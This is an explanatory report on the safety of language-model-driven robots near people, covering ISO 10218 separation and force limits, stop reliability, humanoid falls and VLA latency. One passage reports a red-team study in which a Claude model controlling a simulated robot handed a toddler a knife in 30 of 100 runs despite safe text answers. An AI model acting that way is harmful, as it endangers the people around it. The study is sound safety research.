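# Can Language-Model-Driven Robots Work Safely Alongside People?

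## What language-model-driven robots are, and what sharing a workspace means

A language-model-driven robot gets its plans, perception or movements from a large model trained on text, images or both. An ordinary factory arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed, and more flexible robots have traditionally used separate modules for perception, planning and control. A robot driven by a large model can try to follow an instruction that nobody programmed, such as "hand me the screwdriver", in an unfamiliar room.

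The technology is recent. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large text-and-image model it had trained to generate robot actions directly. Three years later, manufacturers are already promoting such robots for work among people. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the humanoid maker Apptronik, described its Apollo robot as built for "useful work alongside people in real industrial settings" (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*).

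A robot working "alongside" a person may be two metres away or putting a tool into the person's palm, and the evidence on safety differs between the two cases. It also matters which part of the robot's behaviour comes from the language model.

### What the model does on the robot

A large model can serve as a planner that chooses the robot's next action and leaves the movement to other software. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes SayCan as an early milestone of this design. SayCan's language model chose from a fixed set of skills based on how relevant each skill was to the instruction and whether the robot could carry it out. Given "hand me the screwdriver", a planner of this kind might output "find the screwdriver, pick it up, go to the person, release it". Engineers can build and test the skill used in each step beforehand,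 and a supervisor can read the plan before the robot moves.

The plan can still be bad. Song and colleagues point out that purely language-based plans may violate the constraints of geometry, joints or contact, so a sensible-sounding step can be physically infeasible. The four steps above also don't specify which end of the screwdriver faces the person. Some planners write a short program instead of choosing from a list, which gives finer control but can produce unsafe sequences of actions. A slow planner mainly delays the choice of the next step, while the control loop for the current movement keeps running at its own rate. That keeps the motion smooth, but it doesn't protect someone who walks up halfway through a step unless a faster system detects them.

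A model can also act as an observer. In this role, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, monitors the camera feed to check whether a person is within reach, the screwdriver has slipped, or the person's hand has closed around the handle. Its answers don't move the robot, so another part of the system has to stop the robot when the VLM reports that a person is within reach.

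Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 both plans and observes. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. They also report that, on a test of finding the exact video frame in which a critical event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, the model reached 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels almost half a metre in that time. The test covered task events, not people approaching, but the delay is a reason for caution about relying on such a model alone for a protective stop.

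A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three components. A visual encoder converts the image into numerical features, a language backbone combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands such as gripper velocities. Many VLAs output a short sequence of future movements at a time, called an action chunk. When a robot hands over the screwdriver, one learned function can produce the reach, the grasp, the turn toward the person and the release. Developers mostly train that function to imitate demonstrations, so how the robot hands over the screwdriver depends heavily on what the demonstrators did.

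Song and colleagues distinguish planners from action models. A planner computes a plan, A_plan = f_plan(o, l), from the robot's observations (o) and the language instruction (l). An action model computes actions, A_action = f_act(o, l | A_plan), from the same inputs and, optionally, a plan. Without a plan, there may be no readable list of steps to check. Li and colleagues add that a content filter cannot undo a movement the robot has already made.

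Many humanoids now run two models, one that draws up a plan and a vision-language-action (VLA) model that turns the plan into low-level commands. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this as a dual-system architecture. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* recounts a demonstration with Apptronik's Apollo 2. After one spoken instruction that a watering can belonged in a green bin at the bottom of a set of shelves, the robot fetched the can from a table, carried it across and stooped to put it away. If the robot were handing a screwdriver to a person instead, most of the steps would be the same until the last half metre.

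How the two models divide the work affects how well the VLA performs. The VLA in *π0.7* (2026), from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, got only partway through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer when given the whole task in one sentence. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and the company then trained a planner to supply those steps automatically. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 pairs a language model of four billion parameters with a smaller "action expert" of 860 million parameters that produces the movements.

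These roles have begun to blur, because general-purpose models not built for robotics can now steer robots. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) call this perhaps the most surprising recent development in the field in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. Such models can be very slow. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a robot benchmark called RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds for each inference, or run of the model. The Turbo version of GR00T 2, a robot model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, needs about 124 milliseconds to predict an action, roughly 150 times less. Eighteen seconds may be tolerable for sorting objects on an empty table, but a person's hand can enter and leave the robot arm's path several times in that interval, so a faster system has to respond to it.

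### The current systems

Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA. NVIDIA had introduced GR00T 2 the day before. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) calls GR00T 2 a "world action model". It predicts upcoming camera images together with the robot's movements, and 易 explains that this lets it learn from ordinary video of people. The difference between the two kinds of model hardly matters to a bystander, since both output movement.

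Figure, which makes humanoid robots, released Helix 2.5 in September. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports that the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds there, with no earlier data from those homes. The success rate was 56%, compared with 8% when the model was not pretrained on a large dataset of human behaviour and everything else was kept the same.

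Physical Intelligence published π0.7 in April. In October it began offering its latest models, which it did not name, through an online service where customers adapt them to their own robots. Most of the early applications described in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) ran the model in the cloud, and some customers had trouble with network connectivity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* includes a smaller vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs on the robot itself. The risk of a dropped connection is a good reason to keep at least the stopping mechanism on board any robot that works near people.

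| System | Developer and release | Role | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Planner and observer | 57.4% accuracy at sorting video frames into five levels of task progress | Hansen and Xu |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Google DeepMind, November 2026 | VLA | 30% to 100% success, depending on the task | Dotson |
| π0.7 | Physical Intelligence, April 2026 | VLA, can take steps from a planner | Folded laundry on an unfamiliar robot as successfully as expert operators on their first try with it | Physical Intelligence |
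| GR00T 2 | NVIDIA, November 2026 | World action model, does a VLA's job | 71% average success after one demonstration per task, 95% after five | Docca |
| Helix 2.5 | Figure, September 2026 | Whole-body motion for a humanoid | 56% success at chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | IT之家 |

The results come from different tasks on different robots, so they cannot rank the systems against one another.

### Fenced, cooperative and collaborative work

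Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics at the Automate trade show in 2025, drew a distinction that everyday usage tends to lose. By her definitions, which Tech Briefs (2025) reported, work is cooperative when a person and a robot can be in the same place but do not touch the same things. It is collaborative when both can touch the same piece at the same time. (People often call any robot without a fence "collaborative", which hides the difference.)

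Agility's humanoid, Digit, spent that trade show in a confined area, lifting totes from bins onto a conveyor. For a fenced robot, "safe" means that nobody is inside the fence while the robot can move. Usually, a barrier keeps people out and a switch stops the robot when someone opens the gate. If a VLA misreads the scene and the robot drops a tote, only the tote is damaged. People's safety barely depends on the quality of the model, because the barrier protects them.

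In cooperative work, no fence separates the robot from the worker. The robot might load totes while the worker tapes boxes a few steps away, and "safe" means that the robot slows or stops before the worker comes within reach. That depends on detecting the worker early enough and on how far the robot travels before it stops. If the robot drops a tote, the worker won't be hurt as long as the two stay far enough apart.

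Handing over the screwdriver is collaborative work, and the rule about distance fails here because a robot that stops whenever a hand comes within reach can't give anyone a tool. "Safe" has to mean that any contact, intended or not, is too gentle to injure. That depends on the force of the arm, the part of the body it meets, and what the gripper is holding. A push that is harmless from an empty gripper may injure someone if a screwdriver tip is in front. Timing matters too, since releasing too early drops the tool and releasing too late leaves the person pulling against the robot. Much of this depends on the motion the model generates, so the model's behaviour matters far more here than in work at a distance.

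Wise made a related argument that humanoids are harder to make safe than the autonomous mobile robots that came before them. Mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, and they stop when a person gets too close. A humanoid is meant to touch things. It also balances actively, so it can fall if it loses power or control, and cutting the power is not automatically safe for a person next to it.

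She said in 2025 that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids. That remark is now old for this field, and companies have been working on the problem. NVIDIA reports that Agility is building NVIDIA's Halos safety platform into Digit's system for detecting people. Safety functions are the parts of a control system that serve only to prevent harm, and Halos can run them on hardware physically separate from the main AI processor.

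### What a success rate counts

A policy is the learned function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Researchers usually grade a policy by its success rate, the share of episodes, or attempts from start to finish, in which the robot completes the task. Much of this testing happens in simulation. Many safety tests build on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, which Li and colleagues list among the field's key datasets.

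Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks (80%) at least once without any demonstrations of them, while 易 gives the average success rate across 50 such tasks as 40%. The two figures are compatible because a task counts toward the 40 even if the robot completes it only once in several attempts. The average is more relevant to someone who has to work next to the robot.

A success rate leaves out most of what matters for safety. According to Dotson, Gemini Robotics 2.5 packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. The failures could be parts put in the wrong slot or an arm in somebody's way. The 96% could also include unsafe successes, episodes in which the robot completed the task but broke a safety limit on the way, because the rate counts only whether the task was completed.

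### The parts of the question

A robot's success rate at fetching a screwdriver does not measure whether it is fit to work beside someone. The most basic requirements are physical. The robot must keep enough distance from people and, where that is impossible, limit its force to what a body can take. People nearby must also be able to anticipate its motion. Finally, the robot has to wait and stop at the right moments, because even a smooth, predictable movement is dangerous if it continues while a hand is in the way.

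Recognising danger is a separate ability, and good behaviour in text is weak evidence for it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In text the models were nearly always harmless. In control of the robot, the model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in real homes, but the gap between text and control is hard to dismiss. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced a related benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

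Much of this evidence comes from simulation, so its value depends on how much a simulated test can establish about a real bench with a person working at it. If the model alone is not dependable enough, the safety layers between it and the motors have to block its unsafe commands. An assessor then has to certify the model and safety layers together, even though no engineer wrote out the controller's behaviour line by line. The record from warehouses and factories also covers where these robots already work near people, at what distance, and what injuries have followed.

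## How distance and force limits protect a person

A scanner can stop a robot arm when someone comes too close, and a speed monitor can keep the arm slow enough that a collision won't injure anyone. These existing safeguards work the same way whether the arm follows a programmed path or commands from a vision-language-action (VLA) model. If they are separate from the model, they can protect a person even when the model misreads the scene.

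The main rules for these safeguards are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition came out in February 2025, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that set up a robot for a particular job. Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification with distance and force limits for robots that share a space with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the old and new texts clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that the distance formula is now binding. The table of force and pressure limits is still only informative, but it carries more weight because it is now part of the main standard.

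ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Integrators can validate only an application as collaborative, and an application includes the arm, gripper, workpiece and task program. The same arm might therefore pass with a sponge but fail with a chisel. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public and have working adults as operators, so it doesn't cover a family kitchen.

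### Three ways to share a space

ISO 10218 has three methods for collaborative applications. In one, hand-guided control, the person steers the arm by hand, typically while holding an enabling switch that stops the robot when released. A language model contributes little during hand guiding because the person decides where the arm goes.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a gap between person and robot by tracking the person with sensors and slowing or stopping the robot before the two can touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. ISO counts both as collaborative, but by Wise's definitions speed and separation monitoring belongs to cooperative work. A handover therefore has to rely on power and force limiting.

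A robot that relies only on power and force limiting has to move slowly even when nobody is near (*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, 2024). Switching methods according to distance can avoid this. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tried this with an arm that tightened screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. Cameras and a neural network located the person, and the arm slowed to a safe contact speed when the person came near. With the best network, the job took over 15% less time than with a laser scanner.

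### How reliable a stop has to be

A protective stop is a safety function, rated by performance level (PL) from a, the lowest, to e, the highest. To find the level, an assessor looks at how much of the circuit is duplicated, how long the parts last before they fail dangerously, how many faults the self-checks catch, and whether a single cause could disable both channels. Together these give a probability of dangerous failure per hour. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an emergency stop from Siemens, their employer. Its controller stage is rated PL e, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 200 million hours.

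The 2011 edition required PL d for nearly all safety functions. The new edition sets a default for each function, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces several of them. A protective stop needs PL d, as does the function that holds a robot to reduced speed, which can be at most 250 mm/s. An emergency stop needs only PL c, since it works only if somebody presses the button and designers treat it as a supplement to the automatic protective stop. A designer can depart from the defaults after a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots usually need only PL b. Hartmann and colleagues define these as robots with at most 10 kg of moving arm, 50 N of force and 250 mm/s of speed.

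A VLM used to detect people has no such rating. It can still be useful as an early warning, but an integrator can't count it as the protective stop without evidence of how often it fails dangerously. Ding and colleagues applied the same standard to a more conventional device. They left their humanoid's laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument because they had not established its performance level.

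### How much distance a stop needs

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it meets the person. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s once the gap is under half a metre.
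- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake, which is its speed multiplied by the reaction time.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or arm can get into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

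Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s while its gripper moves toward them at 1.0 m/s. The safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The right-hand column below changes only the reaction time, to 1.0 second, as if the stop had to wait for a large model.

| Term | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
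| Robot's movement before braking, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, S_s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total before allowances | 0.89 m | 3.23 m |

The extra 2.34 metres is entirely the distance the person and robot cover while waiting for the slower system to respond, and the person's walking accounts for more than half of it. Slowing the robot therefore doesn't make up for a slow safety system. At 0.25 m/s, with equally hard braking, the fast system needs only about 0.31 metres, but the slow one still needs almost 2 metres. If the response took 18.56 seconds, as each GPT-6 Astra inference did, the robot moving at 1.0 m/s would need about 49 metres.

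The allowances add to the distance. A light curtain is a row of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts one. Its allowance C is 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the sensor's detection capability in millimetres. A curtain with a d of 30 adds 128 millimetres, which brings the first example to about 1.02 metres.

Learned detectors tend to need bigger allowances. Bricher and Müller found that the delay in their camera system could add up to about 1.4 metres to the allowance. Their most accurate network located body parts to within 15 centimetres in depth at close range, but errors could exceed half a metre when the person was more than 5 metres from the camera. In certain poses the system missed the person entirely, which no allowance for position error can cover. They describe the work as a feasibility study with one test subject and one task, not as a certified safety system.

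Distances in real factories are of the same order as in the first example. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two working cells where a laser scanner stops the robot. In one, the scanner's protective field reached 1.744 metres. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep setting off the stop. A small field avoids those stops but requires a slower robot or harsher braking.

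Bajrami and colleagues used a learned pose detector to find a better compromise. A camera recorded where people stood over several shifts, and the software then proposed a field of 1.435 metres for that cell. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across both cells. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and the scanner still stopped the robot, so a detector error could produce a bad proposal but could not prevent a stop. The companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise, and the same arrangement would suit a VLM.

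### How fast a robot may touch someone

When a robot's work involves touching people, its force limits are based on how much force the body can tolerate. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits mainly to a University of Mainz study that measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. Pain begins before injury, so the limits are cautious for people like those in the study. There is still little data, however, and ISO/TS 15066 allows for revising the limits as new studies appear.

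Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring is the person's tissue, with stiffness k. The masses are the effective mass of the robot, m_R, and that of the body part, m_H. "Effective" means the share of the mass that takes part in the blow. If the two meet at relative speed v, the tissue compresses until both masses move together, and by then the spring has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where

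μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces a table from ISO/TS 15066 that gives the chest a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies to sustained pressure and doubles to 280 N for a brief blow.

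The simplest rule for the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 12 kg. That makes μ about 9.2 kg, and v = 280/√(9.23 × 25,000), or about 0.58 m/s. The robot in the distance example moves at 1.0 m/s, which is too fast for contact with a person's chest. The rule is usually too cautious, but Zanella and colleagues point out that in some arm positions the real effective mass is higher than the rule gives, so the calculated speed is too high.

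### A passing blow and a trapped hand

The force limit depends heavily on whether the body part can move away. In transient contact, the standard's term for a passing blow, the arm or shoulder recoils. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps the body part against something solid, such as a bench. A collision can start as one type and become the other. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 N during the first half-second and 140 N after that. This doubling of the limit for the first half-second does not apply to the face, skull or forehead.

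For clamping, the ISO method uses the lower force limit but keeps the same effective mass for the body part, as though it could still recoil. Zanella and colleagues object that a trapped hand can't recoil, so they treat it as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's effective mass. The table applies the formula to the 12 kg robot, using the body values from Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi and the stricter method for clamping.

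| Body part | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed, passing blow | Top speed, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

A free hand is light and moves out of the way, so it tolerates a fast approach. If the same hand is against a bench, it tolerates only about a ninth of that speed. The ISO method would allow 0.68 m/s for the trapped hand, more than four times this stricter limit. The stricter limit seems better for handovers above a workbench, where the person's hand may be trapped. The table also shows that the reduced speed of 250 mm/s isn't safe for every contact, since it is almost twice the limit for the face.

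If the robot can't detect which body part it might hit, the integrator has to assume it could hit the face. For a common research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg, Zanella and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping was possible. At 0.10 m/s, the last half metre of a handover takes five seconds. They calculate that a robot could move more than ten times faster if it was known that it could hit only a less sensitive part and that nothing would be trapped.

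That is a strong incentive to let a camera system identify the nearest body part. The safety of the contact then depends on the camera system being right. If it mistakes a face for a chest, the robot will reach the face moving far too fast.

These figures all concern collisions. When a person and a robot carry a table together, the contact lasts for minutes and may strain the person's muscles and joints. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards contain little about this kind of strain.

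### A known tool and a known workpiece

Safety limits cover pressure as well as force, because a given force does more harm on a smaller area. A force of 140 N produces a pressure of 14 N/cm² when spread over a 10 cm² pad, but 2,800 N/cm² at the tip of a flat screwdriver, which has an area of perhaps 0.05 cm². Zanella and colleagues put the pressure from a foam ball below 50 N/cm² and that from a needle above 1,000 N/cm². According to IBF Solutions, force is usually the deciding limit for broad, padded surfaces, while pressure limits are particularly important for sharp edges on tools and workpieces.

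When pressure is the limit, the permissible speed falls in proportion to the contact area. The tabulated forces typically assume an area of no more than 1 cm², according to Zanella and colleagues. Compared with a 1 cm² contact, the screwdriver tip would cut the permissible speed for contact with the chest twentyfold, from 0.58 m/s to about 0.03 m/s. The robot would then take about 17 seconds to cover the last half metre, longer than most people would wait.

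In an ordinary installation, the integrator knows the gripper and the parts beforehand, and so can round off edges, pick the points where a collision would be worst, and measure the force and pressure there. Bricher and Müller took such measurements on their screwdriving arm with a force gauge, ten times at each of five speeds. The speeds they arrived at apply only to that task, because the result depends on the tool and the arm's pose. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new standard also requires the instruction handbook to state the contact areas and effective masses.

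A policy that picks up whatever someone asks for undermines this procedure. The integrator may have tested the robot with a sponge, and a user may later ask it for a bread knife. The extra weight of a new object is a fairly small problem. If the load in the chest example rises from 2 kg to 5 kg, the permissible speed drops only from 0.58 to 0.54 m/s. Sharpness matters far more, and the force sensors in a robot's joints can't measure it before contact.

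An integrator could keep people at a distance whenever the robot holds anything that isn't on a list of tested objects, though this depends on recognising the object correctly. This compromise is more practical than restricting the robot to the listed objects, which would give up much of the reason for using a large model. It is also more practical than treating every object as if it were as dangerous as a blade, which would make the robot too slow to be useful.

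Turning the screwdriver so that the handle goes first would also help, but Zanella and colleagues found no published controllers that actively manage the contact area during an interaction. A VLA generates its movements as it goes, so nobody can measure every possible collision in advance. That is less of an obstacle, because a speed cap applies on any path, and software such as a control barrier function can enforce it.

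### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

Both methods also rely on the robot being harmless once it has stopped. For an arm on a fixed base, the surest way to stop is to cut power to the motors, which engineers call Stop Category 0. The arm then brakes or coasts to a standstill, but a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-step falls over. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because the standards are written for machines that become safe by going passive.

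A test cell was built to find out exactly where certification fails. In it, a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the curtain, a safety-rated controller sent a wireless stop signal, and the robot had to come to a balanced standstill. It could move again only after an operator reset the system by hand.

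Established methods can rate equipment like the curtain and the controller up to PL e, but the robot's part of the stop was harder to rate. In the Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues used for comparison, the last stage is a pair of switches that cut the power, and manufacturers know how often such switches fail. In the humanoid, the last stage is the balance controller, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Its rate of dangerous failure is unknown, so it has no performance level. The team did not claim certification for the complete system.

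In an emergency, a humanoid robot depends on the complicated software that keeps it upright, and even when that software works, it can't always bring the robot to a safe stop. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They call a state stoppable if, with at least a chosen probability, a fallback controller can bring the robot from that state to a stable stance without a fall or a forbidden collision on the way.

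To learn which states qualify, they replayed a task in simulation, triggered the fallback controller at many different moments and recorded whether the robot ended up standing. Most moments were easy, so they concentrated further trials near the boundary between success and failure. As the robot worked, a neural network trained on the results estimated how likely a safe stop was. An estimate below the threshold could trigger the stop while it was still possible. They also ran the method on a real G1.

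This is a sensible way to reduce falls, but it gives a probability from a learned model, which an assessor can't use as a failure rate to determine a performance level. Sun and colleagues also restricted the method to a known task in a known environment, while a robot that takes spoken requests may face unfamiliar tasks and environments.

Anyone who works near a walking robot needs more room than the distance formula gives. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall that topples forward can hit a person well beyond 0.89 metres, with much of its body weight behind the blow. ISO 10218 offers little help because it doesn't cover the hazards of a robot moving around. Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids, a gap that ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill. A VLA-controlled arm fixed in place avoids the risk of toppling, and a stable wheeled base avoids most of it.

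## How a VLA generates motion, and whether a person can predict it

People who work next to a robot arm rely on its safeguards, but they also watch where it is heading and keep their hands out of its way. This soon becomes easy with an ordinary factory arm, because it repeats the same path all day. A vision-language-action (VLA) model generates a new path on every attempt, usually with some randomness, and it works from camera images that are already a fraction of a second old.

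### From image to movement

Suppose a red cup and a blue cup are on a bench, and someone asks the robot for the blue one. The VLA first encodes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The model in the technical paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) takes up to four camera views, each with up to six earlier frames, so its input can include some record of recent movement.

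The model then generates an action chunk. Physical Intelligence uses chunks of 50 actions in its VLAs, normally one second of movement. Such a chunk is like a table with 50 rows, one for each moment, and a column for each joint. At first the software fills the whole table with random numbers. A neural network then takes in the table together with the encoded images and instruction, and estimates how far each number should shift and in which direction. The software applies a fraction of that shift and runs the network again. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write one such pass as

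A_new = A_old + (1/n) × v(A_old, o, τ)

Here A is the table, o is the robot's observation, v is the network's estimated shift, n is the number of passes, and τ runs from 0 to 1 as the table goes from noise to finished movement. In the ideal case, an entry that starts at 0.9 and belongs at 0.4 would drop by 0.1 on each of five passes. This method is called flow matching. Diffusion is similar, but the network estimates the noise in the table and the software removes part of it on each pass.

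The early passes probably matter most to a bystander. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that they set the overall shape of the path, while the later ones mainly refine details. If so, the early passes determine the arm's route around an obstacle while the table is still mostly noise.

The robot's controller carries out the rows in order. Most of the robots in the π0.7 paper run at 50 rows per second, and a heavier arm, the UR5e, runs at 20. The robots use only the first 15 or 25 rows of each chunk before switching to a new chunk based on newer images. According to Black and colleagues, using more rows makes the robot slower to respond to anything new, while using fewer makes jerks more likely because successive chunks may follow different routes.

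### How long the robot moves on an old image

Once the model has generated a chunk, later camera images don't change it. If a hand enters the scene just after the camera takes the image for one chunk, the arm doesn't respond to the hand until the robot moves on to the next chunk. The longest such delay is roughly the inference time plus the time the robot spends on the chunk. The last column of the table below gives that sum for three published setups, the third from *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026).

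| Model and setup | Actions used per chunk | Inference time | Longest movement on an old image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on a two-armed robot that pauses between chunks | 25, at 50 per second | 76 ms, plus 10 to 20 ms for the network | about 0.6 s | Black and colleagues |
| π0.7 | 15 or 25, at 50 per second | up to 240 ms allowed for in training | up to 0.54 or 0.74 s | Ai and colleagues |
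| π0.5 in simulation | 8, at 20 per second | about 150 ms | 0.55 s | Chen |

In 0.74 seconds, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 37 centimetres, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.2 metres. By comparison, the protective stop in the earlier separation example reacted in 0.1 seconds.

Inference time depends heavily on the size of the model and the hardware. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) measured 103 to 243 milliseconds on one graphics card, an RTX 4090, as the vision-language part of the model grew. GR00T 2's Turbo version takes about 124 milliseconds. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) timed a compact VLA called SmolVLA at 405 milliseconds on an older card. For π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, Agouzoul lists estimated delays of about 53 milliseconds on a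 computer inside the robot and 273 milliseconds over a 4G connection to a slow cloud server. The 4G delay is longer than the 240 milliseconds that Ai and colleagues allowed for when they trained π0.7.

Old images hurt performance even when nobody is nearby. In simulated LIBERO tasks, Agouzoul fed SmolVLA images that were 20 control steps out of date, and its success rate fell from about 61% to 10–12%. The best remedy was a small extra network that corrected every action using the newest image, which kept success at about 58%. Black and colleagues point out that little moves on its own in most simulated benchmarks of this kind, so the loss presumably came from the robot's own motion, and a person's moving hand would make the task harder.

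A high replanning rate can also make the robot's information seem more current than it is. The system in *Acting While Understanding* (2026) replans at every control step, but its actions rely on an interpretation of the scene that refreshes only three to five times a second. A hand that appears just after a refresh has begun could have no effect on the robot's actions for two refresh periods, or 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. *RAVEL* (2026) addresses this with a lighter pathway that feeds new observations into the actions while the slower encoder is still running. This seems the better design for a robot with people around it.

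### Joining one chunk to the next

The simplest way to run a VLA is to stop the arm whenever the model is computing. In Chen's example, the robot moves for eight steps, then stands still for three. This is slow, and a bystander could easily take a longer pause to mean the robot has finished.

Computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving removes the pauses, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the current one. In an example from Black and colleagues, the current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new chunk takes it under, so switching halfway requires a violent change of direction. Averaging the two chunks makes the change less abrupt but can produce an unusable path. When the team tried averaging on a real two-armed robot with 100 milliseconds of added delay, the arms shook so badly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

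Their remedy, real-time chunking, takes the rows of the old chunk that the robot will carry out while the model generates a new one. The software fixes those rows as the start of the new chunk and has the model fill in the rest to match. With a 50-row chunk, a delay of six rows and a new chunk every 25 rows, the first six rows are fixed. The software guides the next 19 toward the old plan, less strongly with each row, and leaves the last 25 free. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a later version that uses only the fixed rows and teaches the model during training to continue from them. π0.7 uses this version.

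Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with pausing and averaging in 480 episodes, which took 28 hours of robot time and included tasks such as lighting a candle, folding shirts and making a bed. When they added 100 and then 200 milliseconds of delay, the rate of progress held steady with real-time chunking, while the pausing robot became slower as the delay grew.

Smoother arm motion is easier to follow by eye, so it should help people nearby. But the robot is still acting on images that are just as old, and staying close to the old plan might even delay a change of course. None of the six tasks had a person reaching into the workspace, so the experiments can't show whether it does.

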